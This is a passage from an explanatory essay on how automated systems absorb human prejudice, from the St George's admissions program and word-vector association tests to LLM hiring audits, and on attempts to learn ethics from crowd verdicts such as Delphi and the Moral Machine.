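Rough arithmetic shows why the figure could not reassure anyone that the program was fair. Suppose the panel would have turned away 60 of 2,000 applicants because of their race or sex and interviewed 60 others in their place. A program that ignored race and sex but otherwise copied the panel perfectly would disagree with it about those 120 people, or 6% of the applicants, and agree about the other 94%. This is only an illustration, because a correlation between gradings is not a percentage of matching decisions. But a fair program could have scored about as well as Franglen's did, and its author could have raised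 the score further only by adding the panel's prejudice.

The fault therefore lay in Franglen's aim of reproducing the panel's gradings, since penalising foreign names improved the match just as rewarding good exam results did. When colleagues questioned the rules about names and birthplaces, he assured them that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make little difference, but the program discriminated because it followed those earlier decisions.

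Like Tanaka with the baker, Franglen watched people exercise a skill and wrote down something that they had not. Some selectors may not have realised that they marked down foreign names. Others may have known and preferred not to say so, in which case the practice was a secret and not tacit knowledge in any deeper sense. When Collier told Franglen that the program was illegal, he replied that it used to be worse.

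The program was as consistent as he wanted, but its consistency meant an applicant called Patel no longer had a chance of getting a less prejudiced reader.

Amazon tried something similar with modern machine learning. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company's engineers had trained models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers made the models neutral to those terms but could not be sure the models would not discriminate in other ways, and Amazon disbanded the team. Amazon's models had learned to mark women down without any instruction to consider sex, whereas at St George's somebody had written the penalty into the program.

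### Word vectors and the association test

Both organisations had fed past selection decisions into their systems. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) showed in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* that a machine can learn prejudice from ordinary text, without any record of who got an interview.

They studied word vectors. Their main set, called GloVe, represents each word by about 300 numbers. Its makers derived these from counts of which words occur within ten words of one another in a collection of web pages containing 840 billion words. "Coffee" and "tea" turn up in similar company, so their vectors point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is the cosine of the angle between two vectors x and y:

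cos(x, y) = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ / ( √Σᵢ xᵢ² · √Σᵢ yᵢ² )

It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Caliskan and colleagues modelled their test on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. Most people are quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. Psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of how closely people associate the ideas that share a key.

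The version for word vectors replaces speed with cosines. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The association of a single target word w is

s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

and the effect size is

d = [ mean of s over X − mean of s over Y ] / standard deviation of s over all the target words.

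Here is an example with invented cosines for two flowers and two insects.

| Target word | With "love" and "peace" | With "filth" and "poison" | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.6, 0.4 (mean 0.5) | 0.1, 0.3 (mean 0.2) | 0.3 |
| daisy | 0.4, 0.2 (mean 0.3) | 0.2, 0.2 (mean 0.2) | 0.1 |
| wasp | 0.1, 0.3 (mean 0.2) | 0.3, 0.3 (mean 0.3) | −0.1 |
| flea | 0.0, 0.2 (mean 0.1) | 0.5, 0.3 (mean 0.4) | −0.3 |

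The flowers have a mean s of 0.2 and the insects −0.2, a difference of 0.4. The standard deviation of the four values is about 0.22, so d is about 1.79, out of a maximum of 2.

To test whether the difference could be due to chance, the researchers divide the target words into two equal sets in other ways and count how often the difference is at least as large as the original. Four words can be divided in only six ways, so even the perfect separation in this example could easily be luck. The real test used 25 flowers and 25 insects, which can be divided in more than 100 trillion ways.

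The table gives some of the results alongside the effect sizes that psychologists had found in people. The last column comes from a second set of vectors, which Google built from news articles.

| What the test compares | People | Web text | News text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers or insects with pleasant words | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| European American or African American names with pleasant words | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
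| Men's or women's names with career words, as opposed to family words | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Science or arts words with male terms | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Young or old people's names with pleasant words | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

In the web text, the preference for European American names was nearly as strong as the preference for flowers. The program produced both associations from one round of counting, without any instructions about insects or race. The same vectors also contained facts about employment. The closer an occupation's name lay to words such as "she" and "woman", the higher the percentage of American workers in it who were women tended to be, with a correlation of 0.90 across 50 occupations.

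Caliskan and colleagues warned against comparing the first column directly with the others, because the human figures describe variation among people and their own figures describe variation among words. The race result was much weaker in the news text, and the age result disappeared. They attributed this to the smaller collection of text, in which many names are rare, but newspapers may also write about people differently from the rest of the web.

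A large d shows that the test separates the two sets cleanly, but the difference between them may be slight. If every value of s in the example were a hundredth of its size, d would still be 1.79, because the standard deviation would shrink too. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) adds that Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that the test systematically overestimates bias.

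The vectors also reflect an association whether a text endorses it or only discusses it. A reader of Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a 2016 post in which Narayanan introduced the research, pointed out that an article attacking the idea that programmers are men would probably strengthen the link between the two words. A child who heard the same article might learn that the idea is wrong.

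Even so, the associations had practical effects. Turkish uses one pronoun for both "he" and "she". At the time, Google Translate turned a Turkish sentence about a doctor into "He is a doctor" and the matching sentence about a nurse into "She is a nurse."

Caliskan and colleagues also suggested that if a program can acquire these associations from text alone, children might acquire some of their prejudices simply by learning to talk. They proposed ruling out this explanation before looking for a more complicated one, without claiming that it was true. But a program that has counted words in billions of sentences is weak evidence about children, who hear far fewer sentences and can see how people behave.

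### Models that reject stereotypes when asked

Unlike word vectors, chatbots can answer questions about, for example, women managers. Developers train chatbots further on people's ratings of their answers, partly to stop them from producing prejudiced statements. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the associations remain after this training.

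By the usual tests GPT-4 looked almost free of prejudice. For example, when a question about two people did not contain enough information to single one of them out, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues then gave it and seven other models an indirect test. They listed words in random order and asked the model to write one of two labels, such as "boy" or "girl", next to each. They scored the answers with a formula, which for school subjects is

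bias = (share of "girl" words that are arts subjects) + (share of "boy" words that are sciences) − 1.

A score of 0 means no stereotype, and 1 is the maximum. In one typical answer, GPT-4 labelled seven subjects "girl", five of them arts or humanities, and seven "boy", five of them sciences. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", which scores 1. On average, the eight models showed 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested, and the larger models tended to show them more strongly.

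The researchers also gave the models tasks that involved making choices. In one task, the model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. In another task, it was more likely to recommend the white candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial one. The bias in these choices was weaker than in the word lists, and the models sometimes refused to choose. The bias also shrank when the researchers asked GPT-4 about one person at a time. When asked whether women students should study science, it answered yes 91% of the time.

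These tests leave the model little room to be fair. Someone who has to attach "black" or "white" to the word "awful" has no good answer, and even someone who despises the stereotype could recognise it as the expected answer. Bai and colleagues found that each extra point of bias in GPT-4's word lists multiplied the odds of a biased choice by about 2.7. But they gave it both tasks in a single prompt, so the word list may have influenced the choice that followed. They acknowledge that the choices they set the model closely mirror the word lists, which makes those choices less like real decisions.

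The results still undermine any attempt to certify a model as unprejudiced by asking for its opinions. A model can reject the statement that women are bad managers and then assign the management workshop to Ben, much as an employer can sincerely believe in equality and keep hiring men.

### Hiring audits in 2026

The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024. Researchers have since tested newer models on hiring, using a method that economists developed to test employers. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that they answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés, changing only the names, and that applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview.

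*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applied this approach to 14 language models acting as recruiters, with over 24,000 paired postings for each. OpenAI's models favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points in 2023 and Black applicants by 0.61 points in 2024, but showed no gap by 2026. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while models from 2024 onwards either favoured women or showed no gap.

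The argument from inherited prejudice gives no reason to expect this reversal. The racial prejudice in written text can hardly have reversed in a year, so the most likely cause is something the developers did, such as their later training or their choice of text, although the audit does not establish this. A model may well absorb prejudice from its sources, but its developers can still change how it treats job applications, apparently enough to reverse the bias.

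Other audits have produced different results about what bias remains. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to recommend hiring the woman and rated her as better qualified, but recommended lower pay for her. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran of hiring, lending and medical triage, in which only the applicants' names differed. None of its 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. Asking the model to rate applicants rather than rank them made about as much difference as changing the names. This resembles Bai and colleagues' finding about choices between two people, and it means a company could get a reassuring audit by choosing how to ask the question.

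Comparing averages would miss some effects. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, analysed nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same whatever the name, but the evaluative language shifted slightly, mostly in the most extreme cases. When another model used the summaries to make simulated hiring decisions, the decisions were unstable in both directions but did not consistently disadvantage one group. An applicant could therefore lose a job because of her name even if the totals for her group looked fair.

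Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can also form new prejudices, which nobody taught them, as they explore different choices. A person can form a prejudice in the same way by hiring the first few plumbers from one town, being satisfied and never trying plumbers from elsewhere. If models do this, even training text free of prejudice would not guarantee a fair model.

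### Separating the prejudice from the rest

An engineer might want to keep the association between roses and pleasantness but delete the one between white-sounding names and pleasantness. Both are measured as differences between cosine similarities, and nothing in those numbers shows which association is a prejudice.

An engineer cannot decide which associations to remove from a model by checking which are true. The link between nursing and women accurately describes the American workforce, but an employer should not hold it against a man who applies for a nursing job. The link between roses and pleasantness is not a fact about roses, yet nobody objects to it. A model might also be unable to recognise a racist remark if the engineer deleted everything connected with race or sex. Bai and colleagues make this point, saying they do not necessarily want a model with no associations.

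*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, a 2016 draft of the word-vector study by Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, defines prejudice as bias that is "identifiable only by its negative consequences". Those consequences happen to people, outside the text, and someone has to judge them harmful. The draft concludes that no algorithm could remove prejudice by itself.

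Narayanan went further in his post and claimed that removing bias from a model's representation of language necessarily makes the model represent meaning less accurately. Hal Daumé III, a computer scientist who later worked on the résumé summaries, objected in a comment that maleness is correlated with the word "doctor" but is not part of its meaning. Bryson conceded in her reply that it might be going too far to say that all bias is meaning. Daumé's objection seems right, but it doesn't help engineers much, because counts of neighbouring words do not separate a word's meaning from what is merely correlated with it.

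Narayanan proposed leaving the associations in place and controlling how the system acts on them, as people can learn not to act on theirs. This is more promising, and the hiring audits suggest that something like it can work. But it also needs a standard for what is acceptable, and Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* quotes him as calling for "an explicit way" of determining that.

At St George's that standard came from the Race Relations Act and from colleagues who were appalled. The panel's past gradings could not have supplied it, because the panel had rewarded exam results and European names alike. Outside standards also change, and they can be mistaken. Lowry and Macpherson condemned the school and called for crèches so that mothers could work. Yet they wrote that it was easy to see why employers might discriminate against women, who were more likely to want time off for their families,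 and counted this among "unpopular but valid points". Many readers would now see some of the same prejudice in that remark. An engineer who used their editorial in 1988 as a guide to removing prejudice would have removed only some of it.

People who agree that a system must not discriminate can disagree about what this requires. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* treats a small advantage for Black applicants as a fault, because its standard is equal treatment. Someone who thinks employers should make up for past exclusion might call the same result an improvement. Testing more résumés would give a more precise measurement of the advantage, but it would not settle this disagreement, because evidence of what people do does not establish what they ought to do.

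### Is a program easier to correct than a selector?

Defenders of algorithms reasonably reply that people have the same prejudices, and that a program is much easier to examine than a person. Collier needed only a few moments at a screen to see what happened when he changed one applicant's race and sex. He could not have run the same test on a member of the panel, who would have known what he was testing and might sincerely have denied any prejudice.

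IEEE Spectrum argues that St George's was caught only because it had put its prejudices into a program, which gave the commission concrete evidence. Discrimination was common in British universities at the time, and St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Collier and Burke had already published an article accusing other London schools of discrimination, but they had no program to use as evidence.

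The reply offers less reassurance that anyone will examine the program. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed it before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Evans raised concerns in 1984, and his manager told him to keep them confidential in case Collier heard. Collier wrote four letters to the dean asking how the school chose its students. He received one answer, which did not address his concerns, and the dean told him that he would not understand the program. The program was the school's only initial screen for about four years. The commission criticised the staff because many did not know what the program contained, and those who did had failed to report it. After the exposure, Collier's colleagues ostracised him.

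Today's systems are also harder to inspect. Franglen's program had a number for a non-European name, which anyone with access could find and delete. A language model has no such number, and Amazon's engineers couldn't find one even in their much simpler models. Models are still easier to test than people in one respect, because researchers can swap the names and compare the results on a scale that would be impossible with human recruiters. But the conflicting audits show that the results depend on how the test is done, and fixing bias on one measure can leave it on another, as when models preferred to hire women but at lower pay.

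So the reply is more convincing about detecting prejudice than about curing it. It also depends on having the right records. The national application form did not ask about race, so St George's program had to infer it, and nobody could check what proportion of minority applicants each medical school was rejecting. The omission had not prevented discrimination and had made it harder to prove, so the commission recommended that the form ask about racial origin.

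## Ethics learned from people's verdicts in Delphi and the Moral Machine

The program at St George's and the word vectors picked up prejudice from material that people had produced for other purposes. Engineers can instead ask people for moral verdicts and train a machine on the answers to teach it right from wrong. People may be fairer when asked directly whether an act is wrong than when screening applications. Their answers can also cover matters that no written rule mentions, such as how late in the day it is acceptable to mow the lawn.

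In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put Delphi, a system of this kind, on a public website. Anyone could type in an act and get a verdict. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, a revised account of the project, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) counted more than four million queries from the public.

### A bank of verdicts

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million examples that each pair an act or a statement with a verdict. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the journal version of the study, that they assembled it from four existing datasets. Most of the examples came from a dataset of rules of thumb for everyday life, which paid online workers had supplied. The researchers included a much smaller dataset of social media posts to counter prejudice. From it Delphi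 learned, for instance, that it is problematic to say that employers should not lower their standards just to hire women.

The researchers used templates to expand the workers' judgements into a set of 1.7 million. For example, a template changed the rule that it is kind to protect other people's feelings into the claim that it is rude to do so, and Delphi learned to agree with the first and disagree with the second. The researchers also added contexts to acts, turned statements into questions and varied the punctuation.

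They then trained a language model with 11 billion weights, which had already learned to answer common-sense questions. Training of this kind usually minimises

−Σₙ log p( jₙ | sₙ )

where sₙ is a described situation, jₙ is the recorded verdict, and p is the probability that the model gives to that verdict. Suppose that three in four workers call an act rude and the fourth calls it fine. The total is smallest if the model gives "rude" a probability of 0.75, so a perfectly trained model would reproduce a poll of the workers. A user who sees only the most probable verdict doesn't learn that a quarter of them disagreed.

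People accepted 92.8% of Delphi's verdicts on 1,000 new examples from the bank. The figure was 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, or 82.8% when its prompt included examples, and 79.5% for GPT-4. Jiang and colleagues concluded that general training is not enough to teach a model to predict moral judgements. However, the comparison favoured Delphi, the only one of these models that had trained on the bank and learned its conventions. Delphi also reached 86.9% in a separate test after training on only a thousandth of the examples, so much of its competence probably came from the ordinary text that the underlying model had learned from earlier.

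Delphi handled context surprisingly well. Its verdict on ignoring a phone call from your parents changed from "rude" to fine if they had abandoned you. Its verdict on mowing the lawn late at night was also "rude", unless you lived in the middle of nowhere. The researchers wrote 259 situations of varying complexity to test this. Whenever an added detail made people's verdicts harsher or milder, Delphi's verdict moved in the same direction, although it matched the size of the change less often. Nobody had written rules for these combinations, so Delphi had learned a fair amount of unstated judgement from examples.

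### What the public found

Visitors to the website soon found weaknesses in Delphi, some of which the philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan describe in Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. Delphi approved of spending $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but not $15 billion. It condemned mashing potatoes violently to feed the children. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Visitors also obtained racist and sexist verdicts, and some that favoured genocide. The institute added a disclaimer within days and later made users accept terms and conditions before asking anything.

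Delphi combined verdicts on situations described in similar words, so a phrase such as "if it creates jobs" could make a monstrous act look better, even though no crowd of workers had approved of genocide. In the same way, "violently" made a harmless act look worse. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports a milder error that the researchers themselves had noticed, in which Delphi treated being in a hurry as an excuse for running a red light. These are failures to predict what people think, and better training could reduce them. Delphi could also correctly predict the verdicts of prejudiced people, which would not count as a mistake in any test of accuracy.

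To look for prejudice, Jiang and colleagues needed a standard from outside the bank and chose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 rights with 213 groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement by Delphi as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements. The rate was about 6% for groups defined by wealth or class, including poor and homeless people, and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

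When the researchers changed the statements to say that people *should* have these rights, disagreement fell to 0.2%. Some of the original disagreements may not have been prejudice, because "People from North Korea have the right to..." can mean either that they are owed the right or that their government allows it, and the second claim is often false.

The bank's verdicts also came mainly from educated, white Americans. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023), an audit of Delphi's answers on American political issues, mentions criticism that crowdworkers are disproportionately white and young. Delphi called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive. More workers from India could correct this mistake, but they would also bring their own prejudices.

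### Principles with a vote

The researchers tried two remedies. For the first, called Delphi+, they selected about 78,000 of the public's queries, many of them about race, gender or other identities, and paid workers to correct Delphi's answers. Training on the corrections reduced disagreement with the human-rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%. The workers still gave their own verdicts, but the researchers had decided which subjects needed more of them.

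The other remedy added explicit principles. The philosopher Bernard Gert had listed ten that he thought most thoughtful people use, such as not killing and not deceiving. The hybrid system collects several verdicts on an act: Delphi's on the whole act, on paraphrases of it and on its parts, and those that follow from Gert's rules. Where verdicts contradict one another, it chooses which to keep by maximising

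Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps verdict i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is the verdict's weight. For each contradictory pair of verdicts i and j, xᵢⱼ is 1 if the system drops at least one of them. The system then decides by majority among the verdicts it kept.

Here is an invented example for "genocide if it creates jobs".

| Source of the verdict | Verdict | Weight |
|---|---|---|
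| Delphi on the whole act | acceptable | 3 |
| Delphi on a paraphrase | wrong | 3 |
| Delphi on "genocide" alone | wrong | 1 |
| "Do not kill", applied to the whole act | wrong | 1 |
| "Do not kill", applied to "genocide" | wrong | 1 |

Keeping all five verdicts scores 9. Dropping "acceptable" loses 3 points but resolves four contradictions, for a total of 10, so the system drops it and answers "wrong".

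The same arithmetic can override a principle. If Delphi had called the act and two paraphrases acceptable, and only one application of "do not kill" had counted against them, keeping everything would have scored 10 and dropping the rule would have scored 12, so the system would have dropped the rule. It treats a principle as one more judgment to weigh, and gives it little weight. The researchers also chose the weights by checking which worked best on trial data, so people's verdicts helped to determine how much the principles counted. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries from the public and 2% less accurate on the ordinary bank. On the difficult queries, accuracy again meant agreeing with most of five workers.

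### The case against moral prediction

Within weeks of Delphi's release, a group of language technology researchers published a response, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). The final version, by Talat, Blix and colleagues, is *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). The researchers used Delphi as their main example, but they objected to any system that produces moral verdicts from descriptions.

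1. A model trained on people's verdicts can at best reproduce what those people would have said at the time.
2. The recorded verdicts are a poor guide even to those people's ethics, because short descriptions leave out too much.
3. A system that gives moral verdicts prescribes, whatever its makers intend, since to call an act wrong is to say that nobody ought to do it.
4. A system that prescribes on this basis treats the average verdict as the correct one.
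5. The average verdict may be wrong, and societies correct it through debate among people who can challenge one another and answer for their views.
6. A model cannot take part in such a debate, and it gives the people it affects little chance to challenge its verdicts.
7. So greater accuracy would not make such a system acceptable.

The claim that a model can only reproduce its workers' views is consistent with how it is trained. The point about short descriptions is also fair, since Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. They also found that some of Delphi's verdicts weren't about morality. Delphi called it "bad" to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is unwise but wrongs nobody. Fuller descriptions and cleaner labels would help with both problems, though nobody can list in advance every fact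 that might matter.

Talat and colleagues' strongest point is that there is nothing to check an average of moral verdicts against. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can be impressively close, and anyone can check it by weighing the ox. Hostility to Roma people is common in much of Europe and in some places the majority view, so a model trained on moral verdicts from those places could learn it faithfully. Talat and colleagues also noticed that including people who disagree improves a survey of moral opinion, but a set of instructions that includes all their opinions contradicts itself.

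Delphi's makers and their critics disagree mainly about whether the system tells people what they ought to do. Jiang and colleagues reply that they designed it to predict people's judgements, not to lay down moral truth. They say that they released the bank of judgements without necessarily endorsing its contents, and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's daily decisions.

They are right that a prediction need not prescribe, but Delphi answered "it's wrong", not "most of our workers would call this wrong". Its makers have also used it to choose the more moral of several possible sentences in a story, and others have used it to keep software agents in a game from harmful acts. In those uses, the prediction determines what happens. *A Word on Machine Ethics* adds that the original Delphi paper listed judging as the last of four stages of a machine-ethics system.

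So the objection applies more to how people use Delphi's verdicts than to the model itself. Social scientists could use the model to study moral opinion if they checked it against proper surveys. The claim that models cannot debate is also out of date, because current chatbots give reasons and respond to objections, while Delphi could only return a short verdict. A chatbot still cannot be held responsible for the outcome, so a company that uses one would have to be.

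### Forty million decisions about car crashes

The Moral Machine, an online game that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016, collected verdicts on a much narrower subject. A self-driving car's brakes have failed, and the player chooses which of two groups it will kill. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) gathered almost 40 million decisions and reported the results in *The Moral Machine Experiment*. Wright (2022), in *A Lesson From AI*, says the game reached 233 countries and territories in ten languages.

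*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) lists the game's nine comparisons. Players chose between people and pets, more lives and fewer, passengers and pedestrians, and staying on course and swerving. They also chose between the young and the old, men and women, the fit and the less fit, people of higher and lower status, and pedestrians crossing legally and jaywalkers. Because the game varied these features at random, Awad and colleagues could estimate the influence of each separately.

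Players had especially strong and widespread preferences for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. But they also tended to spare executives over homeless people and the fit over the overweight, and they spared criminals less often than dogs. Few governments would defend a law requiring cars to hit homeless people rather than executives. Players in countries with greater economic inequality gave more weight to social status, so this preference may partly reflect the society they grew up in.

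In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had ruled that in an unavoidable accident, a car's programming must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. This rules out the players' preferences about fitness and sex, as well as their preference for the young, which was among the strongest in the game. The commission did agree with the players that people come before animals.

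Awad and colleagues thought that a regulator who refuses to give children special protection should be ready to explain this to a public that disagrees, but they did not argue that the commission should give way to it. The players were not a representative sample of that public, since they chose to play and were disproportionately young, male and educated.

### Letting a model of the voters decide

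In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2018), some of the same researchers proposed that a machine facing a dilemma should do what a model of the voters would choose. People cannot vote while a car is skidding, so the system learns a model of each person's choices in advance, combines these models into one, and uses it when a dilemma arises. The researchers built a version from the Moral Machine choices of 1.3 million people. They reasoned that since nobody has produced an agreed set of ethical principles for machines, society's preferences are the best available substitute. As LaCroix and Luccioni remark, this turned a description of what people prefer into a proposal about what cars should do.

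A simplified version with three voters shows how such a system can adopt a prejudice. Suppose that each voter scores an outcome by

score = a × (people saved) + b × (executives saved)

and that the car can save either two homeless people or one executive. The weights below are invented.

| Voter | a | b | Score for two homeless people | Score for one executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
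| Ben | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Carl | 1 | 3.3 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Average | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 2.2 |

Anna and Ben would both save the two homeless people, but the averaged model saves the executive because Carl's preference is strong enough to outweigh theirs.

A simple majority vote would have avoided that result but would still have reflected the prejudice. If the choice is between one homeless person and one executive, Ben and Carl both choose the executive, and Anna has no preference. Adding a million voters like Anna would not change the outcome, because people who give status no weight favor neither side. Averaging in their views makes the prejudice smaller, but any preference that remains will decide the outcome when everything else is equal, so only voters with the opposite prejudice could cancel it.

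The designers could leave status out of the formula. This would work in the example, and it is roughly what the German rule requires. But somebody would then be overruling the voters because they judged that status ought not to count, and that judgment could not have come from the votes.

### What people approve of as evidence

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) object to deriving a machine's values purely from what people prefer or approve of, because this infers an "ought" from an "is". Even if most players would spare the executive, it doesn't follow that a car ought to. The inference needs a further premise, that cars ought to do what most people prefer, and another survey can't provide it. If most people said that cars should follow the majority, that would be one more fact about what people approve of, and it still wouldn't follow that cars ought to do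 so.

They propose that ethical principles should set the standard and data supply the facts needed to apply it. One of their principles requires, roughly, that a person's reasons for acting still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acted in the same way. A driver who uses the hard shoulder to get past a traffic jam fails this test, because if every driver in a hurry did so, the hard shoulder would be jammed too. Traffic data can show whether it would be jammed, but they can't settle whether the driver ought to care.

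The argument is sound, but it leaves open where the principles come from. People accept a principle because it seems right when they think about it, or because it gives the right answers in cases they feel sure of. Both reasons rest on human judgement. If considered judgement is the only evidence in ethics, a machine's designers must rely on it, and they must decide whose judgements count and under what conditions.

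Jiang and colleagues defend Delphi along these lines by appealing to the moral philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls suggested looking for principles behind people's judgements of particular cases. In 1971 he argued that ethics must "work from both ends": people sometimes revise a principle because it gives an unacceptable verdict, and sometimes give up a verdict because it conflicts with a principle they find more convincing. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi supplies only the judgements of cases, and offer the hybrid as a first step towards the rest.

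But in 1951 Rawls wanted to rely on reasonable, sympathetic and well-informed judges who had thought carefully and had nothing to gain from the result, rather than on everyone's first reactions. Delphi's workers labelled short descriptions for pay. The Moral Machine's players made quick choices in a game and heard no arguments against them. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (2018) describes an alternative, testing whether people still hold a view after meeting the arguments for and against it. Researchers could also ask players to choose without knowing which of the people on the road they would turn out to be, which would give them less reason to favour an executive over a homeless man.

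On this view, people's verdicts are evidence of varying quality, and a designer may discount a verdict that depends on haste, ignorance or self-interest. This is a good answer to the claim that data about moral opinion are irrelevant to ethics, but it does not justify a system that follows the average verdict. Even verdicts reached under good conditions can be wrong, since a prejudice that everyone shares may survive careful thought. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's remark that a belief almost nobody in one age could escape may look absurd to the next.

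### Norms that data cannot change

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, proposes to protect a few basic norms from whatever people teach a machine. He begins with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its users. Microsoft withdrew it within a day because it was repeating their abuse. Olson argues that a system that learns all its norms from others is good only if it happens to have good teachers. Even when it learns a true moral belief, it would have learned the opposite just as easily from different data.

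He would therefore give the machine a small set of abstract principles, such as the worth of a human being, and require it to trace its moral norms back to them. It would still learn conventions from people, since a suit is the right thing to wear to a meeting only because other people expect it. The machine would treat a message calling for hatred of Jews as evidence of what its author believed, but not as a reason to share that belief. This is stricter than the Delphi hybrid, in which enough contrary verdicts can override "do not kill".

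Olson adapts his test from questionnaires that psychologists use with children. After a system has learned from ordinary examples, researchers train it again on examples with the verdicts reversed, so that hitting people with a bat becomes acceptable. They also add false exceptions, for example that it is fine to harm people in a coffee shop. A good system should change its verdicts about conventions but not about hitting, while a system that learns only from data will change both.

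The test requires someone to sort norms into moral and conventional ones beforehand, and people disagree about where to draw the line. Olson's own example of a breach of convention is a boy entering a girls' toilet, which many people would consider a matter of privacy and therefore of morals. Jiang and colleagues side with psychologists who deny that the distinction is coherent. The test also measures how firmly a system holds its basic norms, and a system whose basic norms included a prejudice would hold that prejudice just as firmly.

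Olson concedes a related objection, that the machine accepts its principles because its makers put them there, so these principles also reflect what some people think. He replies that very abstract principles depend less on any particular society. This is plausible for "do not harm people", but such principles leave most questions about how to apply them unanswered. Defenders of slavery could have accepted that principle and denied that it covered the people they enslaved.

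### Scores for ethics

Developers often measure progress with benchmarks, standard sets of test questions with a way of scoring the answers. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that a benchmark for ethics is impossible. Scoring a verdict as correct assumes that a correct answer exists and that the benchmark's makers know it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether there are moral facts. Some think that moral statements express feelings and are neither true nor false, and others think that they are all false. A benchmark built from people's answers measures agreement with those people, so calling a high score ethical assumes that their answers are morally correct.

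Dilemmas make especially poor test questions. Philosophers designed the runaway-trolley cases to expose conflicts between moral theories. Most people would divert a trolley from five people towards one, but would not push a man off a bridge to stop it. A theory that counts only deaths treats the two cases alike. If the cases are useful because thoughtful people disagree about them, it makes little sense to mark one answer as right.

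LaCroix and Luccioni also worry that a company could use such a score to advertise its car as more ethical than a competitor's. A Discover headline called Delphi "ethical AI", though the figure behind the headline measured agreement with human judgements.

LaCroix and Luccioni's conclusion seems too strong. A test can use cases on which nearly every moral view agrees, and a system that approves of genocide fails it whether or not moral facts exist. Failing would be a good reason not to use the system, even though passing would not prove it ethical. LaCroix and Luccioni add that a test can never cover all the rare situations in which a machine might do harm. This is also true of brakes and medicines, and people still test them. Their practical advice, to drop the word "ethics" and state whose values a test measures, would be an improvement in any case.

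Another way to assess a chatbot's moral advice is to ask people to rate it, and language models have done well by this measure. In *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people, without saying which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations more highly on almost every quality, including trustworthiness. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by a professional philosopher. Americans rated the model's advice slightly higher for morality, thoughtfulness and correctness.

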